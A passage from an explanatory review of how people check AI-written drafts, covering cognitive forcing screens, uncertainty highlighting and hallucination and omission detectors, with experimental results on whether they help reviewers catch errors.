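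Anchoring was weak for critical findings, those that called for urgent care. The two groups followed the flags on these about equally often (67% and 65%), and the overall gap between them came mostly from non-critical findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical ones. They made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs repeating. If it holds, judge-first screens may help least with the errors an organisation most wants to catch, at least among experts who recognise the danger.

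Judging first made little difference to accuracy. On the findings where radiologists could be expected to agree on the truth, the judge-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the judge-first group scored 94% and the others 96%. Over all findings, the two groups scored 90% and 91%, and the AI alone scored 94%. With 19 participants, these gaps are weak evidence, but they are in the same direction as in the meal experiment, with the judge-first group accepting fewer of the AI's errors and benefiting less from its correct answers.

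The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions, about 5% of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed, and often spent little time looking at its output. They rated it useful for 17% of the images, against 36% in the other group. They were also more likely to think that it slowed them down, though both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

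These were single images of dogs with no clinical history, and no animal's treatment depended on the answers. Radiologists working on real cases would have more information and more reason to be careful.

The next table shows the share of correct answers in each of the four experiments when the AI was wrong. It compares people who had not seen the AI's answer, people who saw it immediately, and people who saw it after a forcing step.

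| | AI not seen | AI seen immediately | AI seen after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | 49% | 8% | 27% (three designs pooled) |
| Agudo and colleagues, criminal cases | 66% | 34% | 43% |
| Chen and colleagues, diabetes | 42% | no such group | 26% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, dog X-rays | no such group | 62% | 66% |

In every study that compared the two approaches, people did better after a forcing step than when they saw the AI's answer from the start, but the difference was statistically significant only in the meal experiment. In every study that also measured performance without AI, people who saw a wrong AI answer, even late, did worse than the unaided level.

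Earlier results are also mixed. Green and Chen had people predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were the most accurate, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. Fogliato and other colleagues ran a similar experiment and found no difference between showing the estimate from the start and showing it after a first judgment.

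Expertise may explain why meal planners abandoned nearly half of their correct answers while radiologists changed almost nothing, but what people know about the AI may matter too. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and were told that the program was right 68% of the time. Only a minority changed their minds. Reviewers who know that a tool is wrong about a third of the time have a reason to stand by their own judgement, which reviewers who have seen only good drafts lack.

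### Delay and request

A fixed delay is the easiest of the three designs to build, but there is little evidence for it on its own. Buçinca and colleagues included it because earlier researchers had found that a slow algorithm improved people's accuracy. They reasoned that a person who waits will form a guess and then check the AI's explanation against it. Their forcing designs, including a 30-second wait, beat the explanations as a group, and the wait did not perform significantly differently from the others.

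The habit and calculation accounts of overreliance differ on whether a plain delay should help. The result slightly favours the habit account, because the delay made checking no easier but was one of three designs that showed an improvement as a group. This evidence is weak, since the improvement may have come more from the other two designs than from the delay.

The value of a delay depends largely on what the reviewer can do while waiting. A reviewer who can see the patient's message can read it and start to form a view, while one who sees only a progress bar just loses the time. For someone reviewing 60 drafts a day, 30 seconds each adds up to half an hour. The experiment disguised its delay as processing time, which a real office couldn't keep up for long because staff would soon notice that every draft takes exactly 30 seconds. It would be more honest to show the source material with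 a line such as "Read the message first. The draft opens in 30 seconds."

An on-request screen shows the draft after a single click. Buçinca and colleagues chose it partly because of evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already thinks, so people may be more receptive to advice they ask for. They expected it to be a light form of forcing, but it may not force anything if a reviewer clicks as soon as the page opens. The software can at least log how long each reviewer waits before clicking, which shows whether they had time to read the source.

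Judge-first screens take more work, but only they record what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. Software can use that record to flag conflicts between the two, and an auditor can use it to check whether a missed error was already in the reviewer's own judgement or came from the draft.

### When the reviewer can't see the mistake

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), a study of warnings about manipulative chatbots, cites a clearer failure. In a trial by Vejandla and colleagues, 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The trial had almost twice as many participants as the meal experiment,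 so it is hard to dismiss as too small.

The nature of the error may explain the difference. In the meal experiment, the overlooked ingredient was visible in the photo, so a participant who paused could find it. A reviewer can't check a prediction about whether someone in a mental health crisis will become violent in the same way. A reviewer who thinks longer about a biased recommendation may find no fact that contradicts it, and may even come up with reasons to agree. This is a conjecture, but it fits the point that an interruption can't supply missing knowledge. If it is right, holding back the draft is promising for a reply that ignores something in the patient's message, but much less promising for a biased risk assessment, reference or performance review.

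### Judging first when the draft is long

A letter or report has no single answer for the reviewer to write down in advance, and asking for a full version would defeat the purpose of having a draft. A compromise is to ask for the few points the text must contain. For example, when the draft is a reply to a patient, the screen shows the patient's message and record but hides the draft. The reviewer types something like "possible ketoacidosis, needs emergency care today", and then the draft opens beside those points.

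The physician would then check whether the reply that blamed a stomach bug includes a sentence about emergency care, rather than judge whether a fluent paragraph sounds right. A programmer could do the same by noting what a function should do with an empty file before opening the AI's code, and a caseworker by writing down the decision and the deadline before opening the letter.

Of the four faulty replies in Biro's simulation, a list should help with the ketoacidosis and the blood clot, because the warning signs were in the messages and the drafts failed to act on them. It wouldn't help with the misspelled medication, since a reviewer wouldn't list the spelling of a drug. It could backfire with the outdated vaccination advice, because a physician who hadn't heard of the change would list the old advice, find it in the draft and feel reassured. So a list mainly helps catch omissions and wrong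 conclusions, and the reviewer still has to check individual facts against their sources.

The X-ray study is a useful guide to the form because its radiologists recorded 33 judgements per image, which is closer to a report than to a single answer. Every field started at "no" or 0%. About three quarters of the likelihood estimates were still at 0% when the radiologists finished, and Fogliato and colleagues couldn't tell which of these were real judgements and which were fields nobody had changed. A list for a draft should therefore start empty. A fixed set of tick-boxes is quicker to fill in, but it covers the same points for every message and so may leave out the one that matters most for a particular message.

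The lay experiments suggest that the main risk comes when the reviewer's list and the draft disagree, because people then begin to doubt judgements that were right. A sensible screen would keep the reviewer's points visible next to the draft, so that dropping one is a deliberate choice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest having radiologists review only the findings on which they and the AI disagree. For text, a language model could compare the list with the draft and mark the points it can't find. It would sometimes get this wrong, and reviewers who came to depend on it might over-trust it too.

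None of the four experiments in the table above asked people to list points before opening a long draft. They dealt with an ingredient, a verdict, a meal choice or a tick beside a finding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is closer to the task of writing because it studies forcing steps applied to an AI's plan for a text. Poonsiriwong and colleagues added forcing steps to longer chatbot conversations and found no detectable benefit. They warn against assuming that results from single decisions will transfer. An organisation that asks reviewers to list points first should treat the practice as a reasonable guess and measure its own catch rate with and without it.

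The main drawback is the added time. The radiologists spent no longer when they judged first, but they had to read the X-ray in either case. A reviewer who has been skimming drafts without studying the source would now have to study it, and skipping that step was how the draft saved time. If the list takes 45 seconds per draft and prevents 7.5 errors per 1,000 drafts, as the new screen did in the earlier invented example, the reviewer spends 100 extra minutes for each error prevented.

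The other drawback is lost goodwill. Radiologists who judged first found the AI useful about half as often, and people who think a step is pointless will find a way around it. A reviewer can type "reply to patient" in two seconds and open the draft. Anyone testing the list should therefore read a sample of the entries as well as count the errors reviewers catch. Empty phrases mean that reviewers aren't judging first. If the entries are specific but omissions still get through, reviewers are changing their minds when they see the draft, and the screen needs to make that harder.

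## How a tool decides which passages to mark as doubtful

Uncertainty highlights are meant to help reviewers find errors by marking the passages of a draft most likely to be wrong. The tool gives each word, claim or line a doubt score and marks those above a threshold. The score can come from the model's word probabilities, a prediction of what people would edit, the model's rating of its own claims, disagreement between several answers, or a check against a source. Each method misses some errors.

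### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of marked passages that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong passages that the tool marks. If a draft contains four wrong passages and the tool marks ten passages, including three of the wrong ones, its precision is 30% and its recall is 75%. Lowering the threshold for marking a passage makes the tool mark more of them, which raises recall but usually lowers precision.

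Precision also depends on how often drafts are wrong. The detector in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) marked about 70% of the false names, dates and citations in long AI answers, along with 10% of the true ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an analysis of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, of which 1.47% contained invented information. If a tool did as well on whole sentences in such notes as the detector did on names, dates and citations, then in 10,000 sentences it would mark 103 of the 147 wrong ones and 985 correct ones, a precision of 9%. A 20-sentence note would have about two false marks, and only one note in five would have a correct mark. If 15% of the sentences were wrong, the same tool's precision would be 55%.

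### The model's own word probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and many systems let software read the probability of the chosen token. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used these probabilities to score each word, averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and then calculating 1 − exp(average).

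Suppose a draft mentions warfarin, a blood thinner, and the model wrote the word as three tokens with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| war | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| far | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| in | 0.99 | −0.010 |

The average logarithm is −0.326, and exp(−0.326) is 0.72, so the word's doubt score is 0.28.

Averaging keeps long words from looking doubtful merely because they have more tokens, but it can also hide a highly uncertain token. In this example, almost all the uncertainty is in the first token, where the model could have started the name of a different drug. After "war", the rest of the word is almost certain. The first token alone would score 0.60, more than twice the score for the word.

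False passages show the same pattern. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), Snel and Oh tested how well such signals separate false tokens from true ones in text by four older open models. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen false token looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best signals scored close to 0.8 on the first token of a false passage but only slightly above 0.5 on later ones. Scoring a passage by its most doubtful token should therefore lose less information than averaging over all its tokens.

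Word probabilities show where the model had several plausible ways to continue. Marking unlikely words would probably catch the misspelled medication in Biro's simulation, since a misspelling is an unlikely string of tokens. It would probably miss the outdated vaccination advice, because a model trained on years of text repeating that advice may give it a very high probability. It also marks sound text, such as an unusual surname, or "physician" where "doctor" would do as well. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, found both problems in computer code. Highlights based on probability marked correct keywords such as "class" and "if", and new variable names, which a programmer can choose freely, but missed a function name that didn't match the instructions.

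In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested ways of finding false details in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They split the text into short units such as names and dates, of which 15% were false, and scored each unit using the word probabilities of another model, Llama 3 8B. Only 18% of the units this marked as doubtful were false (its precision), though it caught 74% of the false units (its recall). Marking every unit would have been almost as precise, at 15%. A more elaborate score had a precision of 38% and a recall of 66%. It counts only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is in general, and raises the doubt for words that depend on earlier doubtful ones. Both results use the threshold that worked best on those biographies, which a real tool wouldn't know in advance.

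### Predicting what a person would edit

Marking the words a model gave a low probability may not show programmers which parts of the code they will need to change. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore asked nine programmers to correct code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, with six programmers working on each task. A token's edit probability was the share of the six who changed or removed it, and the tool marked tokens that at least four had edited. In one task, Codex's code added a stray "0" to every answer, and the tool marked only that character.

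These highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, but a real tool has to predict edits to text that nobody has corrected yet. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, built such a predictor using 1,368 programming problems. GPT-4o wrote the solutions. When a solution failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest repair that passed, and the changed lines became examples of errors. Gros and Devanbu then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, to predict which lines the repair would change.

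Obeso's detector is also a probe, though it was trained on fact-checks instead of edits. Another AI model had looked up each name, date and citation on the web and labelled the ones it couldn't support. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the probe found 72% of the false items while marking 10% of the true ones. At the same rate of false marks, a method based on word probabilities found 30%. The probe's main weakness is that it tends to miss false links between real things, as when a letter names a real drug and a real disease but wrongly says the drug treats the disease.

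Trained detectors can also locate faulty reasoning. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained one to find errors in GPT-4o mini's solutions to maths problems. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was between 64% and 69% on four sets of problems. Two stronger AI models produced the answer key, so the score measures the detector's agreement with them.

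A hospital or company could train a predictor on the edits its reviewers make to AI drafts, which its software already stores. Many of those edits would concern tone, so the predictor would learn to mark problems such as stiff greetings. It would also tend to miss the kinds of error that reviewers overlook, because the stored edits would not include them.

### Asking the model to rate its own claims

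A tool can also ask a model how likely each part of its answer is to be right. Villavicencio and colleagues had GPT-4o mini divide its answers to medical questions into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, then rate each from 0% to 100%. Gros and Devanbu asked GPT-4o to rate every line of its code.

Such ratings concern what a passage means, so a harmless choice between synonyms shouldn't lower them. They also work with models whose internal workings the user can't access. But the model rates a claim using the same knowledge that produced it, so if that knowledge is out of date, the rating will be too high. GPT-4o's ratings separated wrong lines of code from sound ones very well on one set of short exercises, with an AUC of 0.94, but only 0.63 on functions from real software projects.

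The raw ratings also didn't match how often the code was right. A tool can correct for this with a sample of checked drafts. If claims that the model rates at 90% are right 70% of the time in the sample, the tool should show 70%.

### Comparing several answers

A tool can look for doubtful passages by having the model answer several times, because a model that invents a fact may invent a different one next time. Gros and Devanbu had the model write each program once and then five more times with more randomness. A token in the first version got a confidence of 60% if it also appeared in three of the five others. Prose needs a further step, because two replies can give the same advice in different words. Semantic entropy measures how widely the replies are spread once they are grouped by meaning.

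Sampling is good at catching details that vary between attempts, such as an invented citation or a guessed dose. It misses errors the model repeats every time, probably including the outdated vaccination advice, and it marks passages where several different answers would be right. It also requires generating several extra drafts for each one the reviewer sees.

Gros and Devanbu tested four methods on code written by GPT-4o. The table gives the AUC for each, which is the chance that the method rates a line needing a change as more doubtful than a line that was fine.

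| Method | All problems | Functions from real software projects |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained probe | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Model's own ratings | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Five extra samples | 0.72 | 0.75 |

In the last column, the probe had trained only on other kinds of problem. The probe and the self-ratings lost most of their advantage on realistic code, while sampling held up. On long prose answers, sampling did much worse than a trained probe. In Obeso's tests on Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy, a sampling method, had an AUC of 0.71, against 0.90 for the probe. Semantic entropy found 39% of the false items while marking 10% of the true ones.

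### Checking the draft against a source

A doubt score that depends only on the model can't reveal that a patient's record lists a different dose. To find that error, a tool has to split the draft into claims and check each one against a document or database. This can catch a false claim that the model gave a high probability, and it would catch the outdated vaccination advice if the tool had the current guidance. It can't catch mistakes in the source. It also marks true statements that the source doesn't contain, such as general advice to drink plenty of fluids.

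Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, tested several checkers on 2,700 AI-written texts. Each text came with its source documents, and people had marked the unsupported passages. Scores are calculated by character, so a checker loses precision if it marks a whole sentence when only a date is wrong.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31% | 71% |
| o3 | 44% | 63% |
| SOPO, a small model trained for this task | 67% | 60% |

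GPT-5 found the most unsupported text, but more than two thirds of what it marked was supported. SOPO's marks were more reliable, though it missed two fifths of the unsupported text overall and more than half in summaries. GPT-5 and o3 both date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

SOPO was much better at judging whether a text contained any unsupported passage, with 88% precision and 82% recall. A warning that a draft needs a careful read may therefore be more reliable than a mark on a particular phrase.

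### Finding what the draft leaves out

A tool can't highlight a missing warning, because there are no words to mark. Asking a model whether anything is missing doesn't help much either, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each pair identical except for one error, and tested eight versions of an AI checker that could also read the transcript of the consultation. The checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a removed fact. Chance would give 50%.

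*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could spot text removed from non-medical material and found that they did worse when there were fewer omissions. Putting placeholders in the gaps helped substantially, but a tool would need to know where the omissions were to insert them.

A better way to find omissions is to list the facts in the source and check whether each one appears in the draft. Fox and colleagues tested this in two ways. A multi-step version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, and a single long prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The best of the eight ordinary checkers with a tolerable rate of false alarms flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. Both of Fox's versions still missed most omissions, and both failed when the note restated the removed fact elsewhere.

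Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, also start from the source. They replace one fact in it with alternatives, such as a different date, and measure how much the probability of the unchanged summary changes. The probability should change more if the summary includes the fact than if it leaves the fact out.

A long medical record contains hundreds of facts that don't belong in a summary, so the tool also has to identify which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions to train and test a model that predicts which sentences of a record clinicians would include in their own summaries. For each new AI summary, a language model then checks which of the 100 highest-ranked sentences the summary leaves out.

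Two clinicians reviewed the tool's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them judged 56% of the suggestions to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 28%. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, the figures were 33% and 7%. The tool takes less than 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary. Its recall is unknown because nobody read the full records to count every omission.

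### What the reviewer sees

The designer also has to choose how to show the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues coloured the background of each word, with darker red for more doubt, and showed the exact figure when the user pointed at a word. Obeso and colleagues used yellow and left out scores below 0.4. The programmers interviewed by Vasconcelos and colleagues strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought might distract them and slow them down. They also wanted to know why the tool had marked something, which a probability alone doesn't show.

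The threshold controls how many marks appear. Villavicencio and colleagues let users adjust it, and the programmers asked for the same control. The default matters more, because many reviewers will never change it. A sensible way to set the default is to decide how many marks a reviewer can realistically check per draft, then measure precision and recall at that level on the organisation's own drafts. Borrowing a threshold is risky. Fox and colleagues found that thresholds set on their test notes didn't carry over to notes from commercial AI scribes.

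A tool can mark only doubtful passages or colour every phrase by its score. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared display styles in two experiments with 208 people. Participants preferred and trusted the version that coloured every phrase, and said it made answers easier to check than plain text did. These opinions don't show whether people found more errors. If the tool scores a falsehood as safe, colouring every phrase gives that falsehood a reassuring colour, while marking only doubtful passages leaves it looking like ordinary text.

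Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting* gives designers an example of marks based on word probabilities, and Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting* gives an example of marks based on likely edits. Both warn that measures against overreliance can backfire and advise testing them with the system's actual users.

Omissions need their own list beside the draft. Clinicians who tested OmitEHR saw each suggestion with its source sentence, the type of note it came from, a short explanation of its context and buttons for recording a verdict. The source sentence lets a reviewer judge a suggestion without searching the record. Fox's multi-step checker also grades how serious each missing fact is, so a screen could list the most dangerous omissions first.

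## Whether marking doubtful passages helps reviewers

Reviewers look harder at highlighted words and may look less hard at everything else. Marks therefore help only if the extra errors reviewers catch in marked passages outnumber the extra errors they miss elsewhere. In most experiments where researchers made sure the marks fell on real problems, people caught more errors or worked faster. Marks taken straight from a model's own scores have helped much less. In one experiment, such marks made people agree with the AI more often without making their answers more accurate.

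### The Accenture experiment

The consulting firm Accenture and MIT ran the experiment closest to ordinary office work. According to Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, 140 of the firm's research professionals each had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two companies. They received ChatGPT's text and the prompts behind it, and could use as much or as little of the text as they liked.

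MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment that used three colours to mark ChatGPT drafts. Orange meant a statement might be untrue, and purple meant the text matched the prompt, Accenture's databases or public sources. A blue list below the draft showed items from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. The researchers randomly assigned people to see all three colours, only orange and blue, or plain text.

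| | Plain text | Orange and blue | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, compared with plain text | – | no significant difference | 43% and 61% on the two summaries |

On one summary, people who saw plain text missed 31% more errors than people who saw marked text. On the other, they missed 10% more. The article gives only these relative figures, so it's unclear whether people with marks caught most of the errors or only a few.

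The gain on omissions was much larger, which supports listing them separately from the highlights. But each missing item appeared in a prompt that the participants also had, so software could easily find it by comparing the prompt with the draft. Listing a warning that a patient needs but nobody asked for would be much harder. Even with the list, people missed about half of the omissions.

People who saw the purple marks took much longer than those with plain text and found no more omissions than those who saw only orange and blue. Perhaps they stopped to check the purple passages too, or needed time to interpret three colours. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to mark text as probably correct.

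The researchers produced the highlights with a mixture of algorithms and human work, not a working detector. Participants heard that Accenture might one day develop such a tool. The results therefore show what people can do with good marks, and an office that buys a detector with the precision and recall described in the previous section should expect less. Accenture also had an interest in the outcome, since it had developed the tool and employed the participants.

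The researchers left some errors unmarked as attention checks. These errors could have shown whether people with marks skimmed the rest of the text, but the article doesn't report results for them separately. It is unclear whether the overall drop in missed errors includes them. If it does, any increase in missed unmarked errors was smaller than the decrease in missed marked ones.

The marks had no significant effect on people's trust in language models or their willingness to use them. People who saw the marks also didn't feel more aware of which errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, an MIT researcher who worked on the experiment, takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors. A simpler explanation is that people who fix whatever is marked in orange don't learn much about finding unmarked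 errors. If so, getting used to the marks won't prepare reviewers any better for errors the tool misses.

### Search answers and code

Colour also helped people using an AI search tool in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments. Participants had to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The last question included a car for which the model tended to give the wrong cargo space, because it used the figure with the seats up. On that question, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, against 47% of those with the AI tool. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the tool asked again.

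In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool. One group saw its answers in plain text. Another saw a red background on any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw the red marks plus a green background on all other measurements. On the question where the tool was likely to be wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those with red marks and 58% of those with red and green, so green again added little.

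People who saw coloured marks did better because they checked more, and mostly when they needed to. On the second question, where the tool was usually right, 24 of them began by asking it to compare the two cars directly, and five of those followed up in a useful way. On the third, where the tool was often wrong, 31 began this way and 15 followed up. Among people with plain text, 19 began this way on the second and third questions, and only two of them followed up usefully on either question.

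Spatharioti and colleagues designed the task so that the marks would be reliable. Behind the scenes, they gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third question. The tool therefore tended to assign low probabilities to its mistakes, and anyone who asked again got the right figure. A model drafting a real letter may give a false figure a high probability and repeat it when asked again. Even under these favourable conditions, more than 40% of participants who saw the marks chose the wrong car.

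The programming study by Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two ways of choosing what to mark. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three pieces of faulty code from Codex, with ten minutes for each. One piece had no marks, one had marks on the tokens the model gave a low probability, and one had marks on the tokens earlier programmers had edited most often. Each kind of mark covered about 200 characters across the three tasks, so the two differed only in placement.

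| | No marks | Low word probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the marks, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based marks than with probability-based ones, but the speed difference between edit-based marks and no marks could be due to chance, as could all the differences in tests passed. The time limit made the results harder to interpret, because 70% of programmers ran out of time with no marks or with probability-based marks, compared with 44% with edit-based marks.

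Probability-based marks barely changed the behaviour of programmers, who kept 74% of the tokens when marked and 77% of the same tokens when unmarked. One programmer said of these marks, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Edit-based marks did change behaviour. Programmers kept 35% of those tokens when marked and 54% when unmarked.

The same data give a clue about whether marks make people neglect the rest. Programmers with edit-based marks kept 87% of the unmarked tokens, while programmers with no marks kept 79% of all tokens. That looks like neglect, but the 79% includes the faulty tokens that the tool would have marked, which programmers often changed anyway. The averages imply that the marks covered about 23% of the tokens, so the share of the remaining tokens that programmers kept when they saw no marks was roughly:

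(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) ÷ 0.77 ≈ 87%

This is the same as with marks, so the study gives no sign that programmers neglected unmarked code.

The task with the stray zero does hint at a different problem. The edit-based marks covered only the zero. Deleting it was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed in an untested case. About as many programmers submitted this flawed code with edit-based marks (three of nine) as with probability-based marks (three of ten) or no marks (two of eleven), but those with edit-based marks submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, against 9.1 and 7.5. The numbers are tiny, but people would behave this way if they thought that fixing the marked error finished the task.

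All three experiments used better marks than most real tools would produce, which suggests that better detectors might be enough, but *QE4PE* (2025) casts doubt on this. It had professional translators correct machine translations with marks placed either by people or by software. The human marks brought only limited gains over the automatic ones, and the translators didn't distinguish between them in their own assessments. Any benefit depended on the subject, the language and the translator's speed. Marks may add little because translators compare each sentence with the original anyway. If so, marks should help most where reviewers would otherwise skim.

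### When marks reassure

Villavicencio and colleagues tested uncertainty scores that they had not adjusted to line up with the AI's errors. They analysed responses from 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person saw eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. A quarter saw plain answers. The others saw the same answers with one of three displays: a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on each word according to its probability.

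| | Plain answer | Score for whole answer | Score for each step | Shading on each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Opened a link | 56% | no significant change | 32% | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34% | no significant change | 25% | no significant change |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

No display improved accuracy. Shading each word raised agreement with the AI about equally for right answers (83% to 89%) and wrong answers (52% to 57%). Useful shading would have lowered agreement with the wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shaded words act as local reassurance. A reader who sees a few dark words in a pale paragraph may conclude that the pale words are safe.

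Scores for each step had a different effect. People agreed with the AI no more often, but they did much less checking outside the answer. They also felt less sure of their own answers than people with plain text. Some seem to have counted reading the display's arguments for and against the main claim as checking. One said they hadn't verified the answer because the tool had summarised "all key information". For a reviewer, the drop in checking is the more worrying result, because errors in a letter often show only when someone opens the record.

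The scores were poor guides, and some participants noticed that they didn't match the quality of the answers. Better scores might have helped more. The questions were also hard enough that checking didn't always help. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully online and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. In the car experiment, one more query was usually enough to check an answer, but here people had to interpret medical sources without medical training. A mark helps most when the reviewer can quickly find out whether the marked words are wrong.

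### "I'm not sure, but"

A tool can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied 404 people doing the same kind of task, with eight medical questions and AI answers that were wrong half the time. Some participants had no AI, and others saw plain answers. For the rest, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

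The first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. The general wording had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. People without AI were 74% accurate, so the first-person hedges only undid the harm from the AI's many wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the questions that the AI got wrong. People without AI answered 65% of these correctly.

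| | Correct when the AI was wrong and hedged | Correct when the AI was wrong and didn't hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | – | 33% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 52% | 44% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 48% | 33% |

People who saw first-person hedges on some answers also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge, at 44% against 33% in the group with plain answers. The hedges may have made them warier of the AI in general, the opposite of the reassurance Villavicencio and colleagues describe. Hedges with the general wording had no such effect. Kim and colleagues planned this analysis only after the main ones, so the result needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

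Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so correct answers carried them as often as wrong ones. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by about eight points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by three when the AI was right. On those figures, random hedging improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time (3 ÷ 11.4 ≈ 26%). Most drafting tools are wrong far less often than that, so hedges help only if they appear mainly where the draft is likely to be wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

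A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" makes sense in an answer to the reviewer, but a letter goes out in the reviewer's name. If the reviewer misses the hedge, a patient may read that their doctor isn't sure about a dose. The software should therefore put the doubt in a note beside the draft, such as "I'm not sure this dose is current. Please check the record." Kim's experiment tested hedges at the start of short answers, so it is unknown whether a note in the margin would work as well.

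### What people like

Two studies with professionals did not measure whether people found more errors, though their results might seem to favour heavy use of colour. In one, by Do and colleagues, 208 IBM employees preferred answers with a colour on every phrase. The colour raised their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale from 2.6 to 3.3 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second.

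The answer was the same throughout, and in the first experiment about half of it was false. But the tool now pointed out the falsehoods, and the researchers had made sure that it did so correctly. It is reasonable to trust such a tool more, but it would not be reasonable to trust an ordinary detector more because its colours look the same.

Participants' ratings of how easy the answers were to check were less consistent. In the first experiment, they rated answers with every phrase coloured as easier to check than plain ones, but in the second the difference could have been due to chance. Colouring every word or term made checking feel harder in the second experiment, which had more coloured terms, and a full-page letter would have many more. Everyone rated the plain version first, so they already knew the text when they judged the coloured ones.

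Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, studied 26 professionals, including documentary makers, journalists and story consultants, who used an AI tool to develop stories about climate change. The tool quoted documents and gave numbered citations. One version also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely the words matched the source, and opened the document at the right place when a user clicked the quotation.

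With the underlines, trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7, and people pointed at citations and quotations an average of 21 times each, against 3.5 without the underlines. Almost all of the extra pointing was at the underlines, which the other version didn't have. People pointed at the numbered citations, which both versions had, 30 times in total with the underlines and 90 times without. They opened sources slightly more often with the underlines, 2.6 times against 1.8, but that difference could be due to chance, and most of the extra visits lasted less than 30 seconds.

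Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations with yellow or red underlines and found that 79 were wrong, a precision of 94%. People pointed at red and yellow underlines more often than at green ones, so the colours drew attention to the right places. The study didn't record whether fabricated quotations were less likely to end up in finished stories. Xu and colleagues also didn't check the green quotations, so the tool's recall is unknown.

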